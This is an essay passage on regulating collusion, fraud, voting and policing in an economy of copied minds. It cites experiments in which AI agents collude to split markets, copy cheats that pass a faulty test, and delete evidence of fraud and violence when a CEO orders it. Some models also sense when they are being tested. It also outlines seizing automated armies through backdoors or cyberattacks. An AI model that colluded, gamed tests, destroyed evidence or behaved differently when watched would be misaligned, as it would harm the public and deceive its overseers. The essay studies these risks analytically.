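| Written ban in the instructions | 44.4% | 68.9% |
| Public rules with automatic sanctions | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The written ban had no reliable effect, and GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it. In the third arrangement, an ordinary program searched the public figures for suspicious patterns. It first warned a firm, then took 35%, 75% or all of its profits for the round, and suspended it as a last resort. Firms that went back to competing could earn relief.

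Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the result with a rule much like Becker's, under which the average sanction must at least match the extra profit from colluding. The penalty may then have to be more than a clan could pay if it had already spent its profits. For example, if a regulator has a 25% chance each year of catching the lawyers' clan, the penalty has to be at least $195.6 million, nearly four times clients' total annual spending on contract law.

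The rules alone did not stop the simulated firms from colluding. The enforcement program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. Automation kept the expense low, but the program had to correct firms constantly, and they had usually started to divide the market before the first sanction arrived in about the fifth round.

The measurement also has a problem, because the program punished specialisation and concentration, the same signs the researchers used to grade collusion. The firms might have learned to avoid those signs while still holding back output. Their profits fell by about 16%, which suggests more competition, but the fines may account for part of the drop. The researchers warn that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds.

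An em regulator would have a harder time deciding what a competitive market looks like. Hardware for a lawyer costs $100 a year, but a price of $50,000 wouldn't by itself prove there was a cartel, because the price also has to cover training. A clan that spent $1 million training the lawyer and limits itself to 1,000 copies needs $1,100 from each to recover the money in a year. If it also spent $1 million on each of nineteen other lawyers who turned out to be useless, it needs $20,100. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict copies from selling the valuable skills they embody, since nobody would otherwise pay for training. The regulator would then have to distinguish a restriction the law supports from one it forbids, using the clan's own accounts of its failures.

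New competitors could undercut a cartel and so reduce some of the need for regulation. In France, three mobile phone companies avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012 and forced them to launch low-cost brands. The lawyers' profits of $48.9 million would attract anyone who could train a rival for $1 million. A state that wanted low prices could pay for that training itself, but this would work only if the newcomer did not join the cartel.

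*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* also recommends mixing AI models from different developers, reasoning that similar agents are more likely to settle on the same strategy. But in the Cournot experiment, where firms compete by choosing quantities, mixed pairs colluded about as much as matched pairs. The models in all six pairings could work out for themselves that dividing the market was profitable, and unrelated ems could too.

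### Who would report a firm of copies

Frauds inside a company leave fewer public signs than prices do, so the law relies heavily on people who happen to find out about them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17%, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, only 7%. Employees have the advantage of learning about a fraud through their normal work.

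Employees also have good reasons to keep quiet about fraud. Of those who exposed it and gave their names, 82% said their employers had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their jobs. Money helps to overcome this reluctance. An American law gives people who expose fraud against the government between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, and successful claimants in the study received an average of $46.7 million. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

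Even with all these people watching, most fraud probably goes unnoticed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the share that is missed from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the scandal at its client Enron, new auditors, investors and journalists examined Andersen's other former clients with unusual suspicion. Earlier research had found these companies no less honest than others. If suspicious examiners find fraud at, say, 9% of them while ordinary scrutiny finds it at 3% of similar companies, ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third of fraud.

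The data showed roughly that, with a best estimate that 33% of frauds were caught (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). This implies that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The cases counted were lawsuits that ended in settlements, so some may have involved carelessness rather than intent. But some frauds presumably escaped even the extra scrutiny, which would make the true detection rate lower.

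A company staffed by copies of one loyal worker would be much less likely to have a whistleblower. If 1,000 unrelated employees know about a fraud and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, somebody almost certainly will. If the 1,000 are recent copies who would all decide the same way, the chance that anybody reports it is 1%. The employer can reduce that chance further by staging fake frauds for the candidate before hiring her and rejecting her if she reports one. Many of her copies would also be spurs, short-lived copies who may end before they can tell anyone outside the company.

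A reward of $46.7 million equals about 458,000 years of an em lawyer's wages, so it would tempt any worker who cared mainly about herself. A loyal worker would refuse it, just as a loyal firm would stay out of the race to confess. If the reward was smaller than the firm's fine, the group as a whole would lose money.

Outsiders exposed most of the American frauds, so detection would not collapse without employee whistleblowers. If every fraud that employees exposed had stayed hidden, the share caught would have fallen from about 33% to 27%. The real loss would probably be greater, because Dyck and colleagues could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists and analysts credited with exposing frauds.

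One remedy is to place outsiders inside the firm. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* proposes whistleblower agents that watch other agents and earn a reward for verified reports. Adding one em from another clan for every 100 of the 490,000 lawyers would cost about $500,000 a year, or 1% of the trade's income. But clients would have to trust these observers with their secrets, and the rewards would give observers a reason to invent reports. AI agents may also be unable to back up their claims with documents or testimony, as human whistleblowers do. Ems could do better, since a court could question them and examine their saved states.

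### Cheating that nobody organised

Misconduct can become widespread in a workplace even when there is no conspiracy for investigators to uncover. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could accept the failure, report the test, or violate its instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, Vaid varied what each agent could see of its teammates' work.

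When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating also rose when Vaid added one sentence telling agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, regardless of the written rule.

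Catching the cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but they stayed in the record where other agents could see them, and 34% of the agents that saw them cheated anyway. Seeing a rejected cheat still taught these agents how to pass the test. A corporate auditor who finds a fraud and circulates a detailed account of it could have the same problem.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In smaller teams, 61 of 80 agents followed one cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and two after a second.

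Warnings largely failed once the system had approved a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that carried no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. An honest em in a firm of copies might therefore do a lot of good by objecting to a scheme, but only before management approves it.

Resetting workers might also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%, which suggests that the notes passed on little of the bad habit. An em restarted from a state saved before a fraud would similarly lose the sense that it was normal, but she would also forget the fraud itself, so her employer could use the reset to get rid of a witness.

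These experiments all used one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. A clan descended from someone like that would be very hard to corrupt by example, while the members of an easily influenced clan could all be corrupted at once.

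### Fining owners, keeping records and limiting clans

Fines on a company fall on its owners, who then have a reason to supervise their managers. This works poorly when the owners can take out the profits and leave the company, like a judgment-proof em, with nothing to pay the fine. Australia's Federal Court has also punished executives directly. When two waste companies agreed to raise their prices, the court fined the companies A$30 million and A$3.5 million. It also fined their former chief executives and banned them from managing corporations for five years.

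A ban on one manager achieves little if the company can hire a copy of her. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* calls this problem identity fluidity. If a regulator punishes an AI called Model A, its developer can change it by 1%, call it Model A.1 and start with a clean record. For ems, the law could apply the ban to the manager's saved state and to every copy started from it since she began planning the offence. This cutoff would be fair because only those copies share the plan.

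The paper also discusses attribution, which means deciding which agent caused a collusive outcome and whether it meant to or drifted into a profitable pattern. Saved states could help with both questions. A law might require companies to save their managers' states every day and keep them for several years. A guilty company would be tempted to delete them. The court could treat a missing archive as evidence of guilt, but then a competitor could frame an honest company by destroying its archive. Having an outside firm store a second copy would reduce both dangers, but thieves could then steal the states from either place.

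Outside auditors have a conflict of interest because the companies they examine pay them. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who did not, and did not clearly gain new business. But the share of frauds exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new professional standard gave them more responsibility, which suggests that better rules can help. Em regulators could go further and assign auditors at random from clans with no members at the company.

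Such scrutiny is expensive but can be well worth the cost. American companies spent about $19.9 billion a year complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the main legal response to those scandals. Dyck and colleagues estimated the annual cost of fraud at $254 billion in 2004 and calculated that the Act would pay for itself if it lowered the share of companies committing fraud by about one percentage point.

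Limiting any one clan's share of a company's staff would bring back some independent witnesses. If clans decide as blocs and each has a 1% chance of reporting a fraud, a company with ten clans has about a 10% chance that somebody reports it, and one with fifty clans has about a 40% chance. Reaching even 40% would mean limiting each clan to around 2% of the staff. Regulators need such limits at least as much. Many agencies rotate their staff so that nobody grows too close to the industry, but rotation doesn't help if each new inspector comes from the same clan as the last.

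The main objection is that a limit keeps companies from hiring the best worker for every job and excludes workers because of their ancestry. Hanson expects em firms and cities to avoid relying too heavily on one clan anyway, because nepotism would put people in jobs that don't suit them. The limit would therefore be less of a burden for most companies. The companies most eager to evade it would be those that wanted workers who wouldn't testify against them.

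### Workers who refuse illegal orders

Companies can act only through their workers, so a company whose workers all refuse to break the law can do much less harm. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes jobs should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Human employees have no duty to obey illegal instructions and are still personally liable if they carry them out, which gives them a reason to refuse that an AI agent may lack.

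O'Keefe and colleagues argue that corporate law is already designed to make companies obey the law. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law. Directors breach their duties if they deliberately cause the company to break the law, and they must also watch for offences by others. The proposal extends this approach to the workers. It would be especially useful for a firm of copies, since testing one saved state provides evidence about every worker started from it.

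Some current models behave as the proposal requires. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told 16 language models to monitor staff messages for a fictional company, obey its chief executive and protect its profits. In the messages, an employee found evidence of fraud, went to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then wrote that he was trapped and bleeding. The chief executive ordered each model to delete the employee's messages.

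Rivasseau ran the test ten times with each model. In 105 of the 160 runs the model deleted evidence, and in 85 of those it first reasoned explicitly about the fraud or violence it was covering up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 refused every time. Developers can therefore build workers who refuse such orders, but many had not done so by January 2026, when employers could still choose from a dozen models that did not reliably refuse.

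A model that refuses to destroy evidence does not necessarily report the crime. The models tried to get help for the injured man in only 16 runs, ten of them with GPT-5.2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never deleted anything, but it never called for help either. A company staffed by such workers could not use them to destroy evidence, but nobody outside would learn of the crime.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises the objection that an agent might obey the law only while it believes somebody is watching. Rivasseau notes that models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Tests of ems would have the same weakness. Nobody can write a rule into a brain scan either, so an employer would have to find a person who refuses illegal orders, and the state would have to check that the employer had not looked for someone who would obey them.

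Somebody must also decide which laws the workers should follow. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists candidates from property law to criminal and constitutional law, and notes that legal ideas such as intent may not suit AI systems. Intent would suit ems well enough, because they have human minds. But workers who refused every order that might breach some regulation would get little done, and if they refused only obvious crimes, they would fail to stop most commercial offences, such as price-fixing, which is seldom obvious to the person entering the price.

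A company could exploit this by dividing the work. It could ask one spur to collect competitors' prices, another to calculate the most profitable price for the whole industry, and a third to update the price list. Each order would appear lawful, and each spur would end before she could compare notes with the others. To prevent this, at least one law-following worker would have to see the whole plan and remember it. The company's managers would be the natural choice, so regulators would have to test them most carefully. Regulators would also have to check that the managers really ran the company and were not a front for an untested copy on a private machine.

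## Who would control the enforcers, and could one state hold the line alone?

Regulators who test a company's managers need someone to test them too. In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson points out that a government that hides spies among its people has to do the same, even more thoroughly, among the officials who manage the spies. If each layer of watchers is a fraction r of the size of the layer it watches, then:

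watchers per resident = r + r² + r³ + … = r ÷ (1 − r)

If watchers are themselves watched at the same rate as residents, a rate of one watcher for every hundred people requires only 1.01 watchers per hundred residents. At one for every two people, there are as many watchers as residents. If everybody has their own watcher, the number of watchers needed grows without limit, so some must go unwatched. A government that wants close surveillance therefore needs enforcers it can trust without checking, which is much of the appeal of copying a whole police force from one tested mind.

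### Police who all decide the same way

If every officer is a copy of one mind that refuses bribes, the force should have little petty corruption, but it would also have no independent officers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways police and soldiers restrain governments today. They can refuse particular orders, and if a government harms them or the communities they come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automation weakens both restraints, and a ruler with copied police would have to keep only one person content.

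Suppose a president orders 200 officers to arrest the members of parliament, and each officer has a 5% chance of refusing or warning somebody. If the officers decide independently, the chance that none of them refuses or warns anyone is about 1 in 28,500. If they are copies who all decide the same way, the chance is 95%. Real officers influence one another, so human coups succeed far more often than the first figure suggests, but a plotter still has to worry that one officer will talk.

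A plotter might not need the officers' agreement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says plotters could take over an automated army through political subversion, backdoors, instructions slipped in by insiders, or a cyberattack. They could be foreign enemies, staff of the companies that built the army, or leaders already in office who seize more power in a "self-coup". The paper refers readers to work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Cyberattacks would be especially tempting to an enemy, because a successful one captures the army instead of destroying it. Bostrom and Shulman make a similar point about whole populations. Massacring humans destroys a country's output, but an attacker who replaces its digital minds and leaves the hardware intact can keep that output.

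The weak point of a copied police force would be the archive holding the saved state from which new officers are made. Shulman suggests replacing officers often so that their loyalties can't drift, but then whoever changes the saved state controls the entire force after the next replacement. If officers serve for a week, a plotter who alters the archive could control the force within a week without persuading anyone.

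### Several clans and several keys

One safeguard is to staff each police unit from several clans and require them to agree before it acts. Suppose each clan has a 10% chance of mistaking an unlawful order for a lawful one, and a 5% chance of refusing an order that is lawful. If the clans' mistakes are independent, the results depend on how many must agree:

| Who must agree | Unlawful orders carried out | Lawful orders blocked |
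|---|---|---|
| A single clan | 10% | 5% |
| Three clans out of five | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| All five clans | 0.001% | 23% |

A majority rule does better than a single clan in both columns. Requiring unanimity makes a coup extremely difficult, but the police would also fail to carry out almost a quarter of their lawful orders. The figures become much worse if one lie, such as a forged report that terrorists have taken over parliament, can fool every clan. The clans also have to serve together in each unit, because if every clan had its own barracks and weapons, a president could send whichever one obeyed.

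Bostrom and Shulman would allow automated security forces only if several groups in society controlled them jointly and there were active measures against coups. If the police were copied minds, parliament could approve the saved states, a court could start the copies and check their fingerprints, and the president could give the orders. Similar separate checks defeated a dishonest host in the CoordX experiments, but a police officer with a robot body and a gun can act without anyone's signature. Joint control also fails if one party captures all three institutions.

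It is harder to decide how long each copy should serve. An officer started from a state saved two years ago remembers the country as it was then. If the president has been closing newspapers one at a time, that officer may be more alarmed than a colleague who got used to each closure. But she knows only what her superiors tell her about the missing years. If she objects, they can end her shift early, and the next copy will not know she did. A court could keep a record of refusals and show it to every new officer. Bostrom and Shulman also suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind veto later changes to it, which would make it harder to alter the officers gradually.

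The hardware for these checks would cost very little. At the running example's price of $100 a year, running 3,000 one-hour tests on candidates from each of five clans would cost about $170. Most of the burden would come from the lawful work that the checks delay or block, and from the time that courts and parliaments spend on supervision.

### How many votes a clan should have

Parliament can't supervise the police if the police, or whoever pays for the most copies, can choose parliament. Suppose the 490,000 em lawyers live in a city where every adult mind has one vote. A candidate could outvote all of them by running 490,001 copies of a supporter for an hour on election day, for about $5,600 in hardware costs. Requiring a year's residence would raise the cost to $49 million if the copies ran at full speed, but only to $490,000 if they ran at a hundredth of that speed. Bostrom and Shulman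 conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society has to change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that people who copy themselves might have to share their one vote with the copies. Nobody could then win an election by copying themselves. But if the 490,000 lawyers belong to ten clans, each descended from one voter, they have ten votes in total, and eleven humans can outvote them.

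This looks like discrimination. The paper proposes that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Yet it argues that limits on digital minds might be fair because humans would accept similar limits on themselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they would probably limit births, and if they could duplicate themselves, they would change the voting rules. The argument is persuasive for someone deciding whether to make copies, but less so for the lawyer who wakes up with 1/49,000 of a vote and must obey the same laws as everyone else.

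Shulman and Bostrom worry that if every digital mind had a full vote, a digital majority could control welfare payments and the property system, on which unemployed humans would depend. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to protect human interests. This would mean manufacturing voters for a good cause, and a party could use the same method to stay in power. They acknowledge that designing minds to consent might be objectionable.

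A state could also limit copying directly. Shulman and Bostrom mention requiring permits, or a bond large enough to meet the new mind's needs. A bond for 80 years of an em's life would be $8,000, far more than a lawyer who saves $2 a year could afford, while a bond for an hour-long spur would be about one cent. Bonds would discourage long-lived copies much more than short-lived ones. For copies made illegally, they would consider reducing the copies' political power so that nobody gains by making them. That would remove one motive for piracy, but a kidnapped lawyer would lose her vote because of her kidnapper's crime.

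### When a copy becomes someone else

One proposal in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion goes further than vote-sharing by treating each family of copies as a single citizen. Each family, or "citizen unit", would get a fixed number of votes and a basic income, whether it had one member or a billion, and would govern itself however it liked. It would have to support any extra copies from its own budget.

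Another participant objected that there is no sharp line between a copy and a child. A lawyer who split from her clan ten minutes ago is almost the same person as the others, but after twenty years in another profession she may agree with them about very little. She has no political voice of her own if she can never leave the clan, but if leaving gives her a full vote, clans can gain extra votes by sending members out.

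The proposal's supporter answered with a yearly quota of new families, tied to economic growth. Applicants who missed out could stay where they were, run very slowly or wait in storage. But Hanson's economy doubles every month, and a quota that grew the number of families at that rate would turn ten families into 40,960 within a year. A thousand human voters would go from a large majority to a small minority. Another suggestion was to let every family split in two once every so many years, but this would give even a united family a reason to split. Two other suggestions avoid this problem. A member could move to any family willing to take her, or people leaving different families could form a new one together, although the second option still adds a vote unless other families merge.

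Members who stay may need protection from their own clan. The original proposal let a clan delete members it could no longer afford. A critic asked how the law could then forbid abuse, since a leader could make a member accept almost anything by threatening to delete her. The supporter suggested an equivalent of child protective services, which would move abused members to foster families. He also argued that someone oppressed by her own copy can hardly complain, because she would have done the same in the copy's place. That is a poor reason to refuse help, since it is at most evidence of how she would behave with power, and she may have changed a good deal since they split.

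Agreements made before copying are another problem. Suppose the lawyer agrees that one of her two future copies will do miserable work so that the other can retire. If the miserable copy can appeal to the protective service, the agreement is worthless, and so are many of the contracts that Hanson expects to keep order cheaply. If she can't appeal, a clan can make any abuse legal by arranging it in advance. A court could enforce ordinary hardship and refuse to enforce torture, but it would have to judge conditions inside each clan, and the inspections would use up much of the money saved by letting clans govern themselves.

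### How quickly a strict state falls behind

A country that settled these questions fairly might still lose to one that ignored them. Shulman argues that rules against profitable uses of ems could be very expensive when economies double every few weeks. A country that let self-sacrificing copies work without restrictions might soon have most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might then drop their rules to keep up, or the leading country might impose its values on them or disarm them.

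How soon this would happen depends on how much growth the rules cost. Suppose two economies start at the same size, and the one without the rules doubles every T weeks. If the rules make the other grow more slowly by a fraction f, then:

time for the unregulated economy to become twice as large = T ÷ f

The table uses a doubling time of three weeks.

| Growth lost to the rules | Rival is twice as large after | Rival is ten times as large after |
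|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 weeks | 19 years |
| 5% | 60 weeks | 4 years |
| 25% | 12 weeks | 40 weeks |
| 50% | 6 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 100% | 3 weeks | 10 weeks |

A rival could therefore outgrow a strict state within weeks only if the rules stopped half or more of the strict state's growth. Shulman's account also suggests that some rules matter more than others. He compares the gain from running fresh copies on short jobs to a one-time multiplier on output. A state that banned this practice would be poorer, but under steady exponential growth it would stay behind by the same proportion. Experiments on thousands of disposable copies would keep producing better workers, so a state that banned such experiments would fall further behind every month.

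The same table applies to Hanson's argument about the cost of spying. If watching everyone all the time halved a state's growth, that state would fall behind twice as fast as one that gave up a quarter of its growth to protect workers. Hanson adds that contact across borders lets people escape, organise through outsiders, or learn that they are worse off. Competition between states would thus weaken tyrannies, but it would equally weaken any humane law that slowed growth as much.

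Ordinary law enforcement looks much safer. A state that spent 1% of its output on police and inspections would take almost six years to fall behind a lawless rival by a factor of two, even if the spending achieved nothing. If the spending prevented enough theft and fraud, the state would grow faster than the rival.

Recent work on AI gives further reasons to doubt a sudden collapse. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers economies that grow faster as they get larger, so the largest pulls away even if every country has the same policies. Trade weakens this effect because countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc. A country with 25% of world output could not outgrow the countries producing the other 75% if those countries traded among themselves. Countries that are behind can also copy inventions. Forethought tentatively concludes that a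 leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, which its own companies would resist because they want to sell abroad.

Copying a rival's advances may help a strict state less than it helps a state that has fallen behind for other reasons. The strict state can buy a better computer from its rival, but it can't adopt the rival's method of training lawyers if its own law forbids that method. It could perhaps import lawyers already trained that way, but it would then be paying for the practice it had banned.

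Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulated competition between two blocs with advanced AI. The model tracked gaps in technology, in how widely each bloc used it, and in hardware. The blocs returned to balance in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within 20 years in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on the assumptions about investment and the length of the initial lead. Even where AI progress sped up further AI progress, reaching that gap took about ten years on average.

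These shares depend on the range from which Sytsma randomly drew the key parameter, so they are not probabilities. More than 60% of the values in that range make a technological lead reinforce itself, and nearly all of the hundredfold gaps came from those runs. When the follower waited until the leader was five times as rich, the strongest package of countermeasures prevented a hundredfold gap in about 12% of the cases with self-reinforcing AI progress and in 93% of the others. A state that plans to keep a costly rule until the damage becomes obvious may act too late.

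One state could probably maintain laws against theft, fraud and most abuse without others joining it, since preventing these harms slows growth only slightly or even speeds it up. Limits on copying, high minimum wages and bans on disposable workers would be much safer if a bloc with most of the world's output adopted them together.

### An upheaval every five weeks

Speed also threatens people in countries that keep up. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and confiscations remain as frequent as in the past, but on digital timescales, an ordinary human would have to live through an implausible number of them. Suppose there is one upheaval per century of experienced time, and most minds run a thousand times faster than humans:

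100 years ÷ 1,000 = 0.1 years, or a little over five weeks

A human who lived for 80 years would see 800 upheavals. She would have at least an even chance of keeping her savings through all of them only if the risk of ruin in each were no more than about 1 in 1,150.

Some causes of upheaval would speed up by less than a thousandfold, because armies still have to move and factories still take time to build. Perhaps upheavals would keep pace with economic change instead. Forethought estimates that national output has recently doubled roughly every 30 years, or a little over three times a century. If the economy doubled every month, that much growth would take a little over three months, and the same human would still see nearly 300 upheavals.

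The fast ems would see nothing unusual, since for them a century would pass between upheavals. So they and humans would want different things from a constitution. If a government served for four calendar years, the ems would wait 4,000 years of their own time to vote it out. If it served for four em years, humans would have to vote every 35 hours. Giving faster minds more votes would favour the rich, because running a mind faster costs more money.

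Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security needs extremely stable peace and social protection, and that AI could make institutions stable enough to provide them. They also advise against making many permanent choices early. Both points are sensible, but an institution stable enough to survive 800 attempts to overthrow it may also resist attempts to correct it.

### One city, one government

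A world government could end the competition that puts strict states at a disadvantage, and might prevent wars between states. Bostrom and Shulman warn that separate states may find it harder to keep the peace if each can reliably stop its people from revolting against a war.

Hanson expects most ems to live in one or a few enormous cities, and thinks this makes a world government more feasible and more likely. Whoever controlled the power and cooling of such a city would control a large part of the world economy without conquering distant countries. Hanson worries more about a world government than about mind reading, because a world government would have no outside competitors. Officers copied from one loyal mind would also replace many of the lazy, corrupt or rebellious officials he counts on to weaken a tyranny.

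With no rival states to compete against, a world government could enforce a minimum wage or a limit on copying that no single state could sustain. It could also tolerate slow, careful police who needed several clans' agreement before they acted. But it would have less reason to keep such checks, since no rival would gain from its mistakes, and people would have nowhere to flee from its police.
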